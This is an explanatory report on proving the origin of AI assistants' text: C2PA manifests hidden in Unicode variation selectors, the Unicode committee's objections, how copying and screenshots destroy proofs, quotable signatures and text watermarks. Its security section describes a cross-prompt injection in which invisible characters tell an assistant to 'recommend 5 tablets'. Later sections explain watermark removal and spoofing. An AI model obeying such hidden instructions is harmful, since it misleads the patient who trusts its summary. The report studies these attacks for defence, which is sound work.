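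Suppose Example AI writes a short Python program for a user. It could put the manifest in a comment, which Python ignores, and anyone who opened the file would see that it had a credential. The hash covers every byte of the file except the manifest block. The format doesn't need NFC here because files on a disk normally keep their bytes, while text that passes through a clipboard may not.

According to the library's documentation, C2PA reserves the invisible method for cases where no other is feasible. Encypher's software also recommends a method for each file type, but any text can use any method. Its table lists Markdown, the simple formatting language that many assistants write in, under both the visible and the invisible method.

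The visible methods don't work well for an answer in a chat window. The window is a web page, so the provider could put a manifest in its head, but that manifest would cover the whole page and wouldn't be included when the patient copies one answer. A comment block would be copied with the text, but then her brother would receive it along with the dose. Only the invisible method can go with the answer without changing how it reads, and even that works only if every program along the way preserves the selectors.

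A provider could also leave the text unchanged and store the manifest elsewhere. C2PA's implementation guidance describes public stores called manifest repositories and mentions text as a format that may need them. The brother's software would hash the answer he received and look for a manifest with the same hash. This resembles the search of a provider's past answers, except that he would get a signed record instead of having to trust the provider's yes or no. To recognise a partial quotation, the repository would also need a soft binding that works on text.

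### The objection from Unicode

The people who maintain Unicode learned of the invisible method only after C2PA had included it in the standard. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) brought it to the attention of Unicode's technical committee in January. Constable, one of the method's critics, represents Microsoft, a founder of C2PA, on that committee.

Their paper quotes C2PA's explanation that it chose variation selectors because they are "specifically designed to be visually non-rendering" and are also valid Unicode characters. Text with a manifest is therefore still plain text, and people can copy and paste it as usual. This is a reasonable case, since the alternatives either lose the proof when someone copies an answer or fill the screen with code. Constable and Hadley also accept that C2PA's design is unlikely to interfere with searching or with the way letters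 join up, the two problems that had counted against an earlier proposal for invisible AI labels. They suggest that the EU AI Act's requirement to mark AI-generated content may have made the matter urgent.

Their objection is that C2PA uses valid characters in an invalid way. A Unicode variation sequence is exactly two characters, an ordinary character followed by a selector. The Unicode Consortium's *Chapter 23*, part of the standard before version 18.0, allows only the sequences in three official lists. C2PA puts thousands of selectors in a row after a zero-width no-break space. Neither that character nor a selector can start a variation sequence, so none of the selectors in the wrapper belongs to a valid one.

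The Unicode Consortium's FAQ *Variation Sequences* says that users can't add their own sequences. It compares doing so to making up a character and advises people to use private-use characters, which Unicode sets aside for anyone to define. These wouldn't have helped C2PA, because a program that doesn't know a private-use character usually displays a box or a question mark. C2PA relied on software keeping unsupported selectors invisible, as the same FAQ says it should.

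Unicode makes unsupported variation selectors invisible so that an older program can still show readable text when a newer one has specified a special form of a letter. C2PA mistakenly treated this as permission to store other data in the selectors. But the Unicode standard could have been clearer, and Constable and Hadley acknowledge that its section on variation selectors doesn't explicitly mention conformance.

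### Why hidden text is a security problem

In March, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) went further than the January paper. In *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, they proposed that software display any selector outside a proper sequence as a missing glyph, the small box shown for a character the font doesn't have. Under that rule, the patient's brother would see "Take 2 tablets a day" followed by about 4,000 boxes.

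The reason was security. Invisible characters can hide information from a reader while a computer still processes it. For example, someone could send the patient a paragraph about her medicine that ends with the invisible instruction "recommend 5 tablets". If she pastes it into her assistant and asks for a summary, she sees an ordinary paragraph, but the model may read the instruction and follow it. Freytag and colleagues call this a cross-prompt injection attack.

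An attacker can copy the recognisable beginning of C2PA's wrapper, so software couldn't rely on that alone to hide genuine manifests and show everything else. The software that draws letters on the screen would have to check a signature, a certificate and a trust list before determining whether to draw a box, which would be an odd job for a font system. Even a valid manifest could contain an instruction, since assertions can hold text that the signer chose.

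A smaller scheme could still work under the March draft. A selector after an ordinary character would stay invisible even if the pair was on none of the official lists, because a later version of Unicode might add that pair. A provider could therefore hide one byte after each ordinary character. "Take 2 tablets a day" has 20 characters, so it could carry 20 bytes. An Ed25519 signature needs 64, but 20 is enough for a short code that leads to a manifest in a repository. Such a scheme still wouldn't conform to Unicode, and it would have to avoid pairs that already have a meaning, such as those that turn a digit into an emoji.

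### What the committee decided

The committee discussed a revised version of the proposal on April 22, 2026. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026), Davis wanted stronger language on making misplaced selectors visible. Scherer replied that the working group had failed to agree on stronger and broader drafts because many difficult cases came up. Constable said the discussion started with an attempt to store metadata in selectors and a misunderstanding about whether this conformed to the standard. He agreed that misplaced invisible characters in general were an important problem, but considered it separate and more complicated.

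The committee adopted formal definitions of a variation sequence and its parts, along with new guidance on the abuse of invisible characters, especially variation selectors. The March draft had also proposed a general definition of misplaced invisible characters, from music symbols to Korean fillers, but the decision doesn't mention one. The minutes refer to wording that recommends making misplaced selectors visible, so the revised proposal kept the idea in some form, though Davis found the wording too weak.

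These changes were for Unicode 18.0, which was published on September 16, 2026, according to the title page of Unicode Consortium's *The Unicode® Standard* (2026). The draft release page, Unicode Consortium's *Unicode® 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026), lists new definitions and requirements for using variation selectors among the changes to the conformance rules. The notes for the test version, Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*, describe the earlier wording as "not completely clear", which makes C2PA's reading of it easier to excuse.

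Unicode has the better argument on conformance. It decides what its characters are for, and a row of 4,000 selectors is not a variation sequence under either the old description or the definition it proposed. The practical effect is harder to predict. Unicode can't make anyone update a font, browser or phone, and many programs will go on hiding the selectors for years, but others may start to show them. A provider that signed its answers this way would be relying on behaviour that Unicode's experts want to end, and its customers would be the first to see the selectors if a program stopped hiding them.

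C2PA kept the invisible method in version 2.4. If boxes appeared after every signed answer, the method would also conflict with C2PA's principle that the standard shouldn't make content less accessible to users.

### What assistants attach today

The large assistants use Content Credentials mainly for images, and none appears to attach them to its written answers. In February 2024, OpenAI began attaching them to images made in ChatGPT, and it later added them to videos from Sora, its video generator. In November 2025, Google began attaching them to images made in the Gemini app. The standard for text is a year old, and a reader would also need a validator that supports it. C2PA requires a validator to support only one version of the specification, so a validator built for an earlier version may conform fully and still not recognise a manifest in a text.

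A credential on an image can even help someone fake an answer. Suppose a forger asks an assistant to draw its own chat window with "Take 5 tablets a day" as the answer. If it does, the picture comes with a valid manifest from the provider, which correctly records that the provider's image generator made the picture. Someone who sees only the company's name and the word "valid" may conclude that the assistant gave this advice.

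### A valid signature on the wrong photograph

In that example the manifest is accurate and the reader misunderstands it. A manifest can also be wrong even though its signature is valid, as happened with Nikon's Z6III camera in 2025. An update released that August let the camera sign photographs as it took them. Within weeks, a user found a flaw in its multiple-exposure mode, which combines a new exposure with a picture already on the memory card. The camera signed the combined image even if the stored picture came from a camera that couldn't sign. If the new exposure was black, the combined image could look just like the stored picture, so the Z6III would in effect sign a photograph it hadn't taken.

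The cryptography worked, with a genuine key, a valid certificate and no changes to the file after the camera signed it. The fault came earlier, in how the camera selected what to sign. C2PA (2025) explains that its specifications set requirements for file formats, signing tools and checking tools, but don't define how companies implement them. A validator examines only the finished manifest, and this one met the requirements.

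Nikon suspended the service and then revoked the certificates it had issued. Revocation is a signal for validators to stop trusting a certificate, but it can't separate the false photographs from the genuine ones, because the camera had signed both in the same way. A trusted timestamp wouldn't have kept the genuine ones verifiable either, because the camera had this flaw from the day it began to sign. Photographers who had done nothing wrong lost their proof of authenticity, and software that doesn't check for revoked certificates could still show a false photograph as authentic.

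A provider that signed text could make a similar mistake if its software attributed a developer's or user's words to the model. If the fault went unnoticed for a year, the provider would have to choose between invalidating the signatures on a year of authentic answers and leaving the false ones with a valid signature. It could limit the damage by using many short-lived keys, as Sharif proposes, and by keeping its own logs so that it could re-sign the authentic answers.

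## What copying, pasting and screenshots do to a proof

Even when a provider signs the right words, the text often changes on its way to the reader. Suppose the patient gets a longer answer this time, and Example AI signs it:

"Take 2 tablets a day. Don't chew them. Stop if you get a rash. Take half if you have kidney disease."

Like many assistants, this one writes in Markdown. The model put "2 tablets" between double asterisks, so the chat window shows those words in bold. The patient can give her brother a detached signature (one she sends separately from the text, as in AEX), a manifest in invisible characters at the end of the text, or a link to the company's copy. In the table, we assume she remembers to send the signature or the link.

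| What happens to the answer | Detached signature | Embedded manifest | Link to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy, invisible characters included | Valid | Valid | Works |
| Copy of the first two sentences | Fails | Stays behind | Works, and shows the other two |
| Bold text pasted as plain text | Fails if it covers the asterisks | Fails if it covers the asterisks | Works |
| Straight apostrophe or quotation marks turned curly | Fails | Arrives but doesn't match | Works |
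| App deletes invisible characters or metadata | Valid | Gone | Works |
| Translation | Fails | Gone, or doesn't match | Works for a reader who knows both languages |
| Retyping | Valid if every character is right | Gone | Works |
| Screenshot | Useless until someone turns the picture back into exact text | Gone | Works only if the picture shows it |

The link works best because it leads to the original answer even if the copy has been changed. The brother can compare the two himself, so he sees the kidney warning even if his sister left it out. The link still has the weaknesses of any shared link, mainly that the user can delete the page.

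Retyping an answer can do less harm to a detached signature than pasting it into a word processor. The hash depends only on the characters, so careful retyping produces the same hash the company got, but a program that curls the apostrophe in "Don't" changes it. For a manifest, copying only the last two sentences is worse than copying only the first two. The manifest sits at the end of the text, so it gets copied too but doesn't match the excerpt, which makes an honest excerpt look like a forgery.

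In the Markdown row, the result depends on which version the provider signed. If it signed the text as displayed, the pasted copy would match, but the version with asterisks that a developer's program receives would not. The provider could sign both versions.

### Why a curly apostrophe can break a signature

Because a hash changes unpredictably with every edit, a forger can't approach the right value by small adjustments. But for the same reason, a mismatch doesn't show how large the change was. The brother's software reports the same failure whether the change is a curly apostrophe or "5 tablets".

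The canonical JSON in AEX and the NFC form in C2PA's text method remove some harmless differences, but not the difference between a curly apostrophe and a straight one. A provider could remove more of them. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) describes SteganoPrompt, a tool that lets teachers hide text in an assignment to catch students who paste it into a chatbot. Before hiding anything, the tool converts curly quotation marks, long dashes, ellipses, non-breaking spaces and bullet points to their plain equivalents, so that text from Word or Google Docs survives. If Example AI's signing software and the brother's checking software both made the same conversions, the curly apostrophe would no longer matter.

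A forger can freely make any change that the canonical form ignores. NFKC, a stronger Unicode form than NFC, replaces the single character ½ with a 1, a fraction slash and a 2, so "Take 2½ tablets" becomes "Take 21⁄2 tablets". Under NFKC the two texts would have the same hash, and a forger could show the second one with a valid signature. NFKC also turns 10² into 102.

It would be safer to include the signed text itself in the proof, instead of only its hash. The software could then show both versions with the differences marked, so the reader could see that only an apostrophe had changed. For a 500-word answer, this adds about 3,000 bytes to the proof.

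### Quoting part of a signed answer

Most people quote only a sentence or two, and an ordinary signature on the full text can't verify an excerpt. Boyar, Erfurth and colleagues (2022) designed one that can, in *Quotable Signatures for Authenticating Shared Quotes*. They designed it for news articles, but it would suit an assistant's answers equally well. It uses a Merkle tree like the one in VCT, with pieces of a single text at the bottom instead of whole conversations.

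With the toy hash, the four sentences give 17, 6, 27 and 9. Joining them by the usual doubling rule gives:

```
              11              root, signed by Example AI
           /      \
         7          30
       /   \      /    \
     17     6   27      9     the four sentences
```

To quote the first two sentences, the patient sends them with the signature, the number 30 and a note that they are sentences 1 and 2 of 4. Her brother hashes them to get 17 and 6, then combines these to get 7. He calculates 2 × 7 + 30 = 44, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 33. If she had written 5 tablets, he would have got 23.

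The quoter can make the excerpt without the company's help, which she would need in VCT. The reader can see that two sentences are missing from the end, but not what they were. If she wants to keep them private, this scheme is a poor choice, because Boyar and colleagues don't try to protect what the quoter leaves out. With a real hash function, someone who guessed both missing sentences word for word could confirm the guess by hashing them and comparing the result with the value she sent for the pair. Related schemes called redactable signatures hide the omitted parts, but they need more computing or larger signatures.

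The proof for a continuous quotation from a text of *n* pieces needs at most 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ − 2 hashes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a 500-word answer split into 30 sentences, that is at most 8 hashes, which take 256 bytes, plus 64 bytes for an Ed25519 signature. If the answer is split into single words, the limit is 16 hashes. Scattered quotations need more hashes. Quoting every second word would take 250, or 8,000 bytes, so the sender might as well send the whole answer.

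The size of the pieces also determines what a dishonest quoter can do. If each piece is a single word, the patient can drop "Don't" from "Don't chew them" and get a valid proof for "chew them", with only a notice that something came before. Boyar and colleagues suggest that the signer could set rules, such as a ban on quoting part of a sentence that contains "not" or "never". Using whole sentences as pieces prevents the worst of these cuts, but both sides' software must divide the text in the same places, and the full stop in "Dr. Lee" or "2.5 ml" can be mistaken for the end of a sentence.

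Hashing by sentence also limits the effect of small changes. If the proof includes all four sentence hashes and a word processor curls the apostrophe in "Don't", the software can report that sentences 1, 3 and 4 are authentic and that only sentence 2 differs. In a translation, every sentence still fails the check.

The excerpt's proof also has to reach the reader. Boyar and colleagues propose that the browser put two versions on the clipboard, one plain and one with the signature attached. A website that supports signatures would use the signed version, and every other program would use the plain one and lose the proof.

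### What apps keep

*Innamark* (2025) reports the most direct test for text. The researchers hid a message in dummy text using ten methods, including their own, then pasted the text into various apps and file types and copied it back out. The table shows how many of the ten messages they recovered.

| Pasted into | Intact | Partly recovered | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text file | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Word document | 7 | 1 | 2 |
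| PDF | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Email | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Microsoft Teams | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| WhatsApp | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Facebook Messenger | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| X | 5 | 1 | 4 |

All ten messages survived changes to font, colour and size, but none survived retyping. The losses followed no simple pattern. One method that uses invisible characters survived Word, email and X but failed in Teams, while another survived Teams but failed in the other three.

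These methods used unusual spaces, look-alike letters and zero-width characters, so they are only a rough guide to C2PA's variation selectors. The evidence on the selectors themselves is mainly general statements. Butler wrote in *Smuggling arbitrary data through an emoji* that data hidden in them "survives most copy/pastes", and Encypher says its manifests persist through copying and pasting. Nobody appears to have published an app-by-app measurement.

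It is also unclear whether a manifest should go at the end of the text. *Innamark* reports that messaging apps and social networks often trim spaces from the end of a message, and attributes the failures of two methods that put their data there to this trimming. SteganoPrompt's developers, however, found the end the most reliable position when software cuts text short. Length is a more certain obstacle, because a 4,000-byte manifest adds more than 4,000 characters and an ordinary post on X can hold only 280.

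In *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat the loss of zero-width characters as a routine effect of copying, but they simulated that loss and acknowledge that some tools keep the characters. They also recall a case where unusual characters survived. In April 2025 the education company Rumi reported that two OpenAI models were leaving narrow no-break spaces in long answers, and these spaces remained when the text was pasted into Google Docs. People took them for a hidden watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training.

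Software may decode a partly deleted manifest into the wrong data. The library *c2pa_unstructured_text* has an optional checksum to detect this, but the checksum isn't part of the standard. In an internet draft, Condrey (2026) proposes marking off the metadata with ordinary ASCII characters instead of invisible ones. An app that deletes invisible characters would have no reason to remove these, but a program that didn't recognize the format would presumably show the reader the whole block.

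More evidence exists for images, but it is indirect because apps process pictures and text differently. C2PA warns that platforms that don't support its standard may routinely remove or corrupt metadata, for example when a social network resizes a picture. In a thread titled *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*, a user reported that an OpenAI image with valid credentials seemed to lose them when uploaded to ChatGPT, although the original file still passed OpenAI's check. This is one person's report, and it relies partly on ChatGPT's description of the file.

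Some platforms may keep the metadata but not read it, which has the same effect for the reader as deleting it. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* discusses a March 2026 study by Indicator in which Instagram recognised some Meta AI images as AI-generated but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, concludes that those three don't read the metadata field that Meta AI fills in.

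Signed images are still rare. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) in a mid-2026 sample had a manifest. Most of the others probably never had one, so this figure doesn't show how often manifests are deleted.

### Signed screenshots

A screenshot turns characters into pixels, so a proof made for the text can't be checked directly against the image. A recipient could recover the text with text recognition software and then check a detached signature, but the check would fail if the software misread a single 1 as an l.

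A phone could instead sign the screenshot. The signature would prove that a particular device captured these pixels, and perhaps when, but not that the page on the screen was real. The patient could edit the answer in her browser, as in the Harvard demonstration, and then take a signed screenshot of the false words. Someone deceived by a fake interface could also take a signed screenshot of it in good faith. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes provenance, which is a file's history, from authenticity, which is whether its content truthfully represents real events.

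Even the claim about the device is hard to trust without special hardware. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), concludes that a conventional offline device can't give high-confidence provenance, because its owner may be able to tamper with the signing. It recommends a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware. Since version 2.3, C2PA's certificates can reflect how secure the signing environment is, so a validator could distinguish a screenshot signed on a hardened phone from one signed by an ordinary program on a laptop.

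The phone's operating system can also identify which app drew the picture. If it signed that fact too, a screenshot from Example AI's official app would be much better evidence, since users normally can't edit what another app displays. This wouldn't help with a screenshot from a browser, because the operating system could confirm only that the browser had drawn the page.

### A code in the picture

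For images, Young and colleagues recommend combining a signed manifest with an invisible watermark that leads back to the manifest if a platform removes it. A provider could do something similar for screenshots of text by printing a short web address or QR code under each answer. The reader would follow it to the provider's record and compare the wording there with the screenshot.

The reader has to make that comparison because a forger can put a genuine code under a false answer. For the same trick with watermarks, C2PA's guidance suggests storing a fingerprint of the original in the record, so that software can check whether the picture matches. The reader also needs to check the address, since a forger's QR code can lead to examp1e-ai.com, where a copy of the company's page appears to confirm the 5 tablets.

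The code has to be long enough that strangers can't guess it. A service that sends 3 billion answers a day sends about 1.1 trillion a year. Eight characters from an alphabet of 32 allow only about that many codes, so after a year almost any guess would open somebody's answer. With 16 characters, about one guess in a trillion would succeed. The company could lower the risk further by creating a code only when the user asks for one.

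A QR code could also hold the signed answer itself, so nobody would have to keep a record online. The patient's four sentences and an Ed25519 signature take up about 170 bytes, and the largest QR code holds 2,953. Her brother's phone would read the code, check the signature with the company's public key and show him the original words. A 500-word answer would just about fit after compression, but such a dense code might become unreadable if a messaging app shrinks the picture. Anyone can also crop a QR code out of a screenshot, whatever it holds.

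### What a missing proof tells the reader

Because so many ordinary actions destroy a proof, readers will see many genuine quotations without one. Suppose people post 10,000 quoted answers, of which 1,000 are fake, and no fake has a valid proof. If a share *k* of the genuine ones keep their proof, then the chance that an unproved quotation is fake is

1,000 / (1,000 + 9,000 × (1 − *k*)).

| Genuine quotations that keep their proof | Genuine but unproved | Chance that an unproved quotation is fake |
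|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,550 | 10.5% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 18.2% |
| 90% | 900 | 52.6% |
| 95% | 450 | 69.0% |

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 quotations are fake. If only 5% of the genuine ones keep their proof, a missing proof is almost no evidence of fakery, because about 10.5% of unproved quotations are fake, compared with 10% of all quotations. An unproved quotation is more likely to be fake than genuine only when more than eight in nine genuine ones keep their proof. Even if 95% keep it, 450 of the 1,450 people under suspicion would be honest.

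A share that high is hard to reach because the provider has to sign the answer, the user has to pass on the proof, the app has to preserve it, and the reader's software has to recognise it. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, only about 66% of genuine quotations arrive with a usable proof, and a quotation without one has about a 24% chance of being fake.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that removing metadata would be an effective way to fool checkers unless they treated its absence as suspicious, which would require provenance tools on all content, synthetic or not. Until those tools are universal, that suspicion would fall mostly on honest people. The World Privacy Forum notes that missing C2PA metadata can already count against content, and Young and colleagues want more research on how to keep people from dismissing authentic media that lack it.

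The share of unproved quotations that are fake also depends on how the quotation reached the reader. A screenshot on social media almost never comes with a proof, so a missing proof there is only weak evidence of a fake. A company that receives signed answers directly from a provider's API has good reason to investigate if one arrives unsigned. A reader can sometimes raise the share by asking for a link. If 80% of honest users would send one when asked, 1,800 genuine quotations would remain unproved, and the chance that such a quotation is fake would rise to about 36%. The other 20% may have deleted the chat, used a work account that can't make public links, or preferred not to let a stranger read the rest of the conversation.

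## Watermarks and model fingerprints

People usually share an assistant's answers with no proof of origin attached. A text watermark puts the evidence in the choice of words, so it survives retyping, or a screenshot if the text is legible.

Text can carry a watermark because a language model writes one token at a time and often has several good candidates for the next one. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" would both do. The choice normally depends on a random number, but with a watermark it depends on a secret key and the preceding few words. Anyone with the key can later check whether the choices in a text fit it more often than chance would explain.

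### A green list and its test

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a scheme simple enough to follow by hand. Before each new token, the software does three things:

1. It hashes the previous token, together with a secret key in the keyed version, and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. It uses the generator to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, here of equal size.
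3. It raises the scores of the green tokens and then lets the model choose as usual.

In the team's main example, the third step multiplies the weight of every green token by about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green word's chance rises from 50% to 88%. But if a red word starts with a 99.9% chance and all the alternatives are green, its chance stays above 99%. The watermark is therefore unlikely to change a dose when the model gives it a probability that high. For the same reason, a sentence of fixed facts carries almost no watermark.

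To test a text, the detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. Text written without the key should be about half green. For *G* green tokens out of *T*, the test computes

z = (*G* − *T*/2) / (√*T* / 2),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the expected half.

Suppose each word is one token, and a 200-word answer contains 130 green words when 100 are expected. The standard deviation is √200 / 2 = 7.07, so z = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high. A 25-word answer with the same 65% share of green words has an excess of 3.75 words and a standard deviation of 2.5, so z is only 1.5. About 7% of unmarked texts would score at least that high. At a 65% share, a text needs 178 words to reach z = 4, the threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used.

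"Take 2 tablets a day" cannot pass the watermark test. Even if all five words were green, z would be only 2.24, and one in 32 five-word human sentences would be all green by chance.

The team tested the watermark on about 500 passages of 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small open model. On average, 159.5 tokens per passage were green, and 98.4% of the passages passed the threshold. Most of the misses were passages where the model had little choice of next word, typically because it was reproducing human text it had memorised. In theory, the threshold wrongly flags 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. This assumes that each token's colour is independent of the others, which isn't true when a text repeats a phrase. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", the detector counts another green token each time an article repeats the full name. It can avoid this by counting each pair of words only once.

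### How SynthID-Text keeps the model's probabilities

A green list changes how often a model uses the words on the list. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text avoids this on average over all keys. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes its method, called tournament sampling. The software hashes the last four tokens with the key and uses the result to give every candidate token a score of 0 or 1. It draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random.

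Suppose the model gives one word a 10% chance and another 90%. The table compares the less likely word's chance under a green list and after one round of the tournament.

| Which word the key favours | Green list | One tournament round |
|---|---|---|
| The rarer word (a quarter of keys) | 45% | 19% |
| The commoner word (a quarter of keys) | 1.5% | 1% |
| Neither (half of keys) | 10% | 10% |
| Average over all keys | 16.6% | 10% |

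The tournament leaves the average at exactly 10%. One round gives a weaker signal than the green list, so SynthID-Text runs several, with new scores in each. A three-round tournament starts with eight candidates and eliminates half in each round. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. The detector averages the scores of the chosen tokens over all rounds, which should give about 0.5 for unmarked text and more for marked text.

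To test whether users noticed its watermark, Google sent a random share of Gemini requests to a watermarked model and compared the ratings of nearly 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test on 3,000 questions, human raters who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side had no significant preference. The watermark increased the time to generate each token by 0.57% on Gemma 7B, a small Google model. Google's method detected more watermarked texts than the best earlier quality-preserving method, at the same text length and a false-positive rate of 1%.

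However, this method also needs the model to have more than one plausible next word, and Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain of their next word. Better models may therefore be harder to watermark.

### Which assistants mark their text

Google DeepMind began watermarking text in the Gemini app and website in May 2024 (Google DeepMind, 2024). It was unclear for longer whether text from the Gemini API was also watermarked. In a forum thread titled *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a responder first told a developer that it wasn't, then checked with the team and wrote that it was.

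Claude uses a version of the SynthID-Text watermark. Anthropic announced this in August 2026, citing EU law. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark applies to all current Claude models worldwide, including those accessed through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The watermark may be unreliable on six older models if a developer changes the settings that control randomness.

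OpenAI developed its own watermarking method, textGrain. In October it announced that it would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks, and API customers anywhere can switch the mark on (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics.

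Editing quickly weakened the mark. In 400-token texts, detection fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%, according to an interview with textGrain's first author, Xiang Li (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). Li said that a watermark can serve only as a lead for tracing a text. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* also describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

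In *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on December 2, the French company Mistral reports that its detector found 91% to 95% of marked texts with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That means about 10 false alarms per 10,000 texts the model didn't write, compared with about 100 at OpenAI's 1%. The companies tested different texts, so the detection rates don't show whose watermark is better. Mistral's method also switches between several hidden sets of keys. With a single key, some earlier watermarks always chose the same word after the same context, so users who repeated a question got less varied answers.

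The patient's brother can't use any of the three big companies' detectors. Anthropic's is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and OpenAI's is open only to approved researchers and expert organisations. Google has no public tool for checking text from its API, and its public detector, described in Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, accepts only images, video and audio.

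Someone who could use a watermark detector would learn less from a positive result than from a signature. The watermark doesn't record the question, the date or the product. An answer from a health app built on Claude has the same kind of watermark as one from Anthropic's own chat window. Anthropic also says the watermark can't be used to distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

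A genuine watermark can mislead readers about whose opinion a text expresses. Claude's translations carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word, so someone could write a long false article in French, ask Claude to translate it, and post the watermarked English version as Claude's opinion. Asking Claude to repeat a text exactly works less well, because copying leaves it no choice of words in which to embed the watermark. A signature on the reply alone would cover copied text too, so in this one respect a watermark is better evidence.

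### Removing a mark and forging one

Watermarks can be attacked by removal, which takes the mark out of text the model wrote, or by spoofing, which makes the detector accept text the model didn't write. *MarkSec* (2026), a framework for comparing attacks on watermarks, analyses the two separately because spoofing aims at false attribution. A teacher has more reason to worry about removal, since a student could use it to hand in the model's text. Spoofing does more harm when someone needs to prove where a quotation came from. Removal leaves a genuine quotation unproved, but spoofing makes the provider's own detector attribute words to the assistant that it never wrote.

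In *Bileve*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) sort spoofing attacks by what the forger needs, and the most demanding kind requires the key. Most watermarks use the same key to make and detect the mark, so anyone who can run the test independently can also watermark their own text. TLS has the same problem with its shared secret. The risk of forgery is a good reason for providers to keep their detectors behind an API, but outsiders then have to trust the provider's result.

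A second kind of attack needs only a large number of the assistant's answers. The forger uses them to learn the watermark's pattern or to train another model. A model trained on watermarked text picks up the watermark, an effect researchers had studied as a way to catch companies that copy a rival's model. *DITTO* (2025) uses it to make one model's text look like another's. The attack worked on green-list schemes and on schemes that work through the sampling step, as SynthID-Text does. *RLSpoofer* (2026) tested five attacking models against six watermarks. Some earlier attacks had needed up to 10,000 training examples or partial knowledge of the watermark, but *RLSpoofer* needed only a limited number of human texts paired with watermarked rewrites.

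Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks like theirs are vulnerable to spoofing. It is less certain how easily someone could forge a particular assistant's watermark, because the provider can change its keys or notice a customer who collects answers in bulk. But a reader who relies on the watermark can't know whether someone has already learned to forge it.

### Small edits that reverse the meaning

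The third kind needs only one authentic answer, which the forger changes slightly. It works because designers want watermarks to survive editing. Suppose a 200-word answer has 160 green words, about the average in the 2023 test, so that z is 8.49. A forger changes "2 tablets" to "5 tablets". This can change the colour of the number and of the next word, because the number determines which words are green after it. At worst, both stop being green, which leaves 158 green words and lowers z to 8.20. The detector still reports a strong watermark, although the assistant never gave that advice.

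Zhou and colleagues showed this with a watermark that uses one fixed green list. The original text compared people with cats and scored 10.9. After they replaced a few words to turn it into an insulting comparison of men and women, it still scored 10.5, far above the threshold of 6. This is a single example, but the arithmetic above suggests such edits should work on most long texts.

A detector can't catch harmful edits by measuring how much of the text has changed. In *DualGuard* (2025), GPT-4.1 rewrote news texts as ordinary paraphrases and as harmful versions. The paraphrases scored 57.88 on one measure of overlap with the original and the harmful versions scored 57.47, but their scores for harmful content were 26.05 and 99.40. A watermark that survives ordinary paraphrasing will probably also survive a harmful rewrite.

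One possible defence is to derive the mark from the meaning of the text. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes two attempts. The first used an existing model that converts text into numbers representing its meaning, but such models often miss a large change in meaning caused by a few words. The second trained the model to react to distortions and ignore harmless rewording, which improved the trade-off between the two. The method still relies on a trained model, which could miss a detail such as a changed dose in a long answer.

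### Hiding a digital signature in the words

Another reply is to put a real digital signature into the text itself, so that people who can check the mark can't make one.

In the version that Zhou and colleagues used for comparison, the model writes 44 tokens normally. The provider hashes and signs them, which gives a 256-bit signature, and each of the next 256 tokens carries one bit of it. In the toy hash, "sleep" has the value 24 and "rest" has 29. If an even hash stands for 0 and an odd one for 1, the model writes "sleep" when the next bit is 0 and "rest" when it is 1. A reader converts the words back into bits and checks the signature with the public key.

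This mark is hard to forge but easy to break. One added or deleted word shifts all the later bits, and when the team randomly changed 10% of the tokens, no text passed. A forger can also go undetected by swapping a word in the second part for another with the same bit. Changing "2 tablets" to "5 tablets" would fail if it turned an even hash into an odd one, but changing it to "4 tablets" would pass if the hash stayed even.

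Bileve adds a statistical watermark to the signature. The software first checks the signature and then, if necessary, how well the words match a long sequence of random numbers that guided the model's choices. The two tests together distinguish five cases:

| Signature | Statistical test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Not needed | The model wrote the text |
| Valid | One part matches badly | Someone swapped words without changing the bits |
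| Valid, but the content is harmful | All parts match | The model's own safeguards probably failed |
| Invalid | Matches | The text came from the model, but someone changed it |
| Invalid | No match | The text came from somewhere else |

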